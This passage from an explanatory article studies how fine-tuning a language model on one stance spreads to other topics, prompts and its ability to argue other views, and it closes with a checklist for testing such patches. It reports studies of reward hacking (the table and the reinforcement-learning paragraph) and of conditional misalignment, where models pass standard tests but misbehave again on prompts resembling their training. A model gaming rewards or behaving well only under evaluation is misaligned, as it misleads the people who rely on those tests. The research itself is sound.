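| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69% → 74% | 70% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1, goblins | 60% → 64% | 51% → 6% |
| Llama 3.1, reward hacking | 88% → 87% | 87% → 25% |

The figure before each arrow is for ordinary fine-tuning, and the figure after it is for fine-tuning with the extra term. Mixing the original model's own answers into the training data worked about as well. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, a similar term cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain.

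This regulariser limits a behaviour to one system prompt, which would suit a company that wants the patch in a single product. For the car ban, however, the developer wants the new answer under every prompt but on only one topic. A version that kept the answers to other questions the same under all prompts would be more useful to most developers, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

### How a side effect can escape the test

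Suppose every training example for the patch begins with "You are a municipal planning assistant", and the developer tests the result with no system prompt. If the answers look unchanged, the test can't show whether the training failed or the model learned the new behaviour only for conversations that begin that way. A model can also tie the new behaviour to any other fixed pattern in the training data, such as a repeated phrase or an unusual format.

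*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports this problem with three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data into the bad data, training afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and training with a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with that prompt. Each remedy could make a model behave well in standard tests, but the model misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training data or the system prompt used in training.

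So the smaller shifts that Graham and colleagues measured after adding neutral data may understate the effect. A slant that seems gone could return when a question about prisons follows several about taxes. For the car-ban patch, the developer should ask some locality questions both on their own and in the middle of conversations about traffic and city centres.

### Losing the ability to argue another view

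A patch may also make a model less responsive to instructions, such as a request for a speech in favour of a ban. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this happens after training on one side of a disagreement about values. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension.

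They measured three things on questions kept out of training:

- **Default:** which answer the model chooses without further instructions.
- **Steerability:** whether it chooses each side's answer when told to follow that side's principle.
- **Recognition:** whether it can tell which answer fits which principle.

By the end of training, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on almost every question, including questions about work and family, which the training didn't cover. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%. Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 updates, each on a single question. The researchers saw similar losses in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, and with other training methods.

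The loss was much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. Scores for answers to instructions that opposed the training fell from 6.3 to 5.1, on a scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 means balance. The training had used only multiple-choice questions, which probably explains some of the difference.

Dierking and colleagues largely repaired the damage with a short round of training on recognition questions, using correct answers for both sides. This brought recognition and steerability above 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained default. The two kinds of question had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice at a closely related task. The researchers did not train a model to withhold a verdict, and nobody knows whether that would damage steerability as badly as training on one side.

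### Why some patches spread and others fall short

Training on economics answers can change a model's views on crime, yet Cao and colleagues' edits often failed on reasoned questions about the stance they had changed. The experiments differed in several ways, which may explain the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | Training data | Model | Effect on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, LoRA | One stance of one politician | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | New stance on paraphrases but rarely with reasons; severe damage elsewhere |
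| Terry | 98 or 99 team names, one question | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Political answers changed in no consistent direction |
| Dierking and colleagues | 219 to 254 questions on one value | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Trained side chosen almost every time |
| Graham and colleagues | 200 questions with reasoned answers | GPT-4.1 | Consistent slant in all ten categories |
| Graham and colleagues | The same 200 | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Smaller slant |

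Fifty human-resources answers had nearly as much effect as 200 economics answers, so the number of examples can't be the main difference between the larger sets. It could still matter between one example and 50, but nobody has tested this by cutting the economics set down to a single question.

The variety of the training data is a more promising explanation. A model can fit one edit by repeating a sentence, and it can fit Terry's data by giving short, firm answers. Neither habit is enough to fit answers to 200 different economics questions, but a consistent outlook is. Experiments with facts support this explanation, because models applied a claim in more tasks after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases. No experiment here has tested it for opinions by changing only the variety of the data.

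Model size alone doesn't explain much. GPT-4.1 shifted more than Gemma 3, but the training methods also differed, and Ye and colleagues found side effects in models with as few as one billion weights. The evidence that the amount of training matters is stronger. Dierking and colleagues found that the trained value became dominant as training went on, and Gemma's slant grew when Graham and colleagues trained it for longer or used LoRA with more trainable weights.

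The remaining explanation is that some training data suggests a kind of person, whose views the model then adopts. Graham and colleagues find signs of this in the answers. A copy trained to write like a snobbish professor of classical music took conservative positions on some taboo subjects but moved to the left on the environment, as one particular professor might. They didn't test whether a persona caused the shift. Zhao and colleagues did intervene on personas, but they measured spread across system prompts rather than topics. Their account predicts the widest spread across prompts when training uses no system prompt, which is how Graham and colleagues trained.

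The same patch can miss some answers it should change and alter others that should have stayed the same. Awasthi and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect changes elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that they include the ones the developer wants. A good score on the lead-pipe question therefore doesn't show how the model will do on the transport plan, or vice versa.

### A procedure for checking a patch

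The developer should run these checks before and after training:

1. **Preview the patch.** Put about five training examples in the original model's system prompt and ask the locality questions. Any change is a warning, but the absence of one is not a clearance.
2. **Ask about unrelated topics.** Include other city policies, contested subjects such as criminal justice, and matters of taste. Score the direction of each change as well as its size, so that shifts to the left and right don't cancel out.
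3. **Ask about other people's views.** The model should still report which Dutch parties support car-free centres, and what a named politician has said about them.
4. **Ask plain factual questions.** Car-free centres should still have cleaner air, if that was the model's answer before, and the case for replacing lead pipes should still get a yes. Compare the length of the answers too.
5. **Change the system prompt.** Test with none, with "You are a helpful assistant", with the prompt used in training, with the one used in the product and with an unrelated persona. Ask some of the questions after a few turns about traffic.
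6. **Give instructions that oppose the default.** Ask for a speech in favour of a ban and another against it, and tell the model to choose as a supporter or an opponent would. If it fails, show it two short arguments and ask which one supports the ban. This separates a model that no longer recognises a position from one that recognises it but doesn't follow the instruction.
7. **Train a control.** Make a second patch with the same number of examples, in the same style and length, on a harmless subject such as choosing a houseplant. If both patches make the model hedge about lead pipes, the form of the answers is the likely cause. Then train the car-ban patch again with a different random seed to see which changes return.

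Multiple-choice questions need to be asked with the options in both orders. When Graham and colleagues reversed the order, the original GPT-4.1 changed its usual choice on 18% of questions and the right-trained copy on 40%. They had always listed the right-coded answer first in their original test, so the right-trained copy's stronger preference for the first option made its shift to the right look like 38 percentage points instead of 27.
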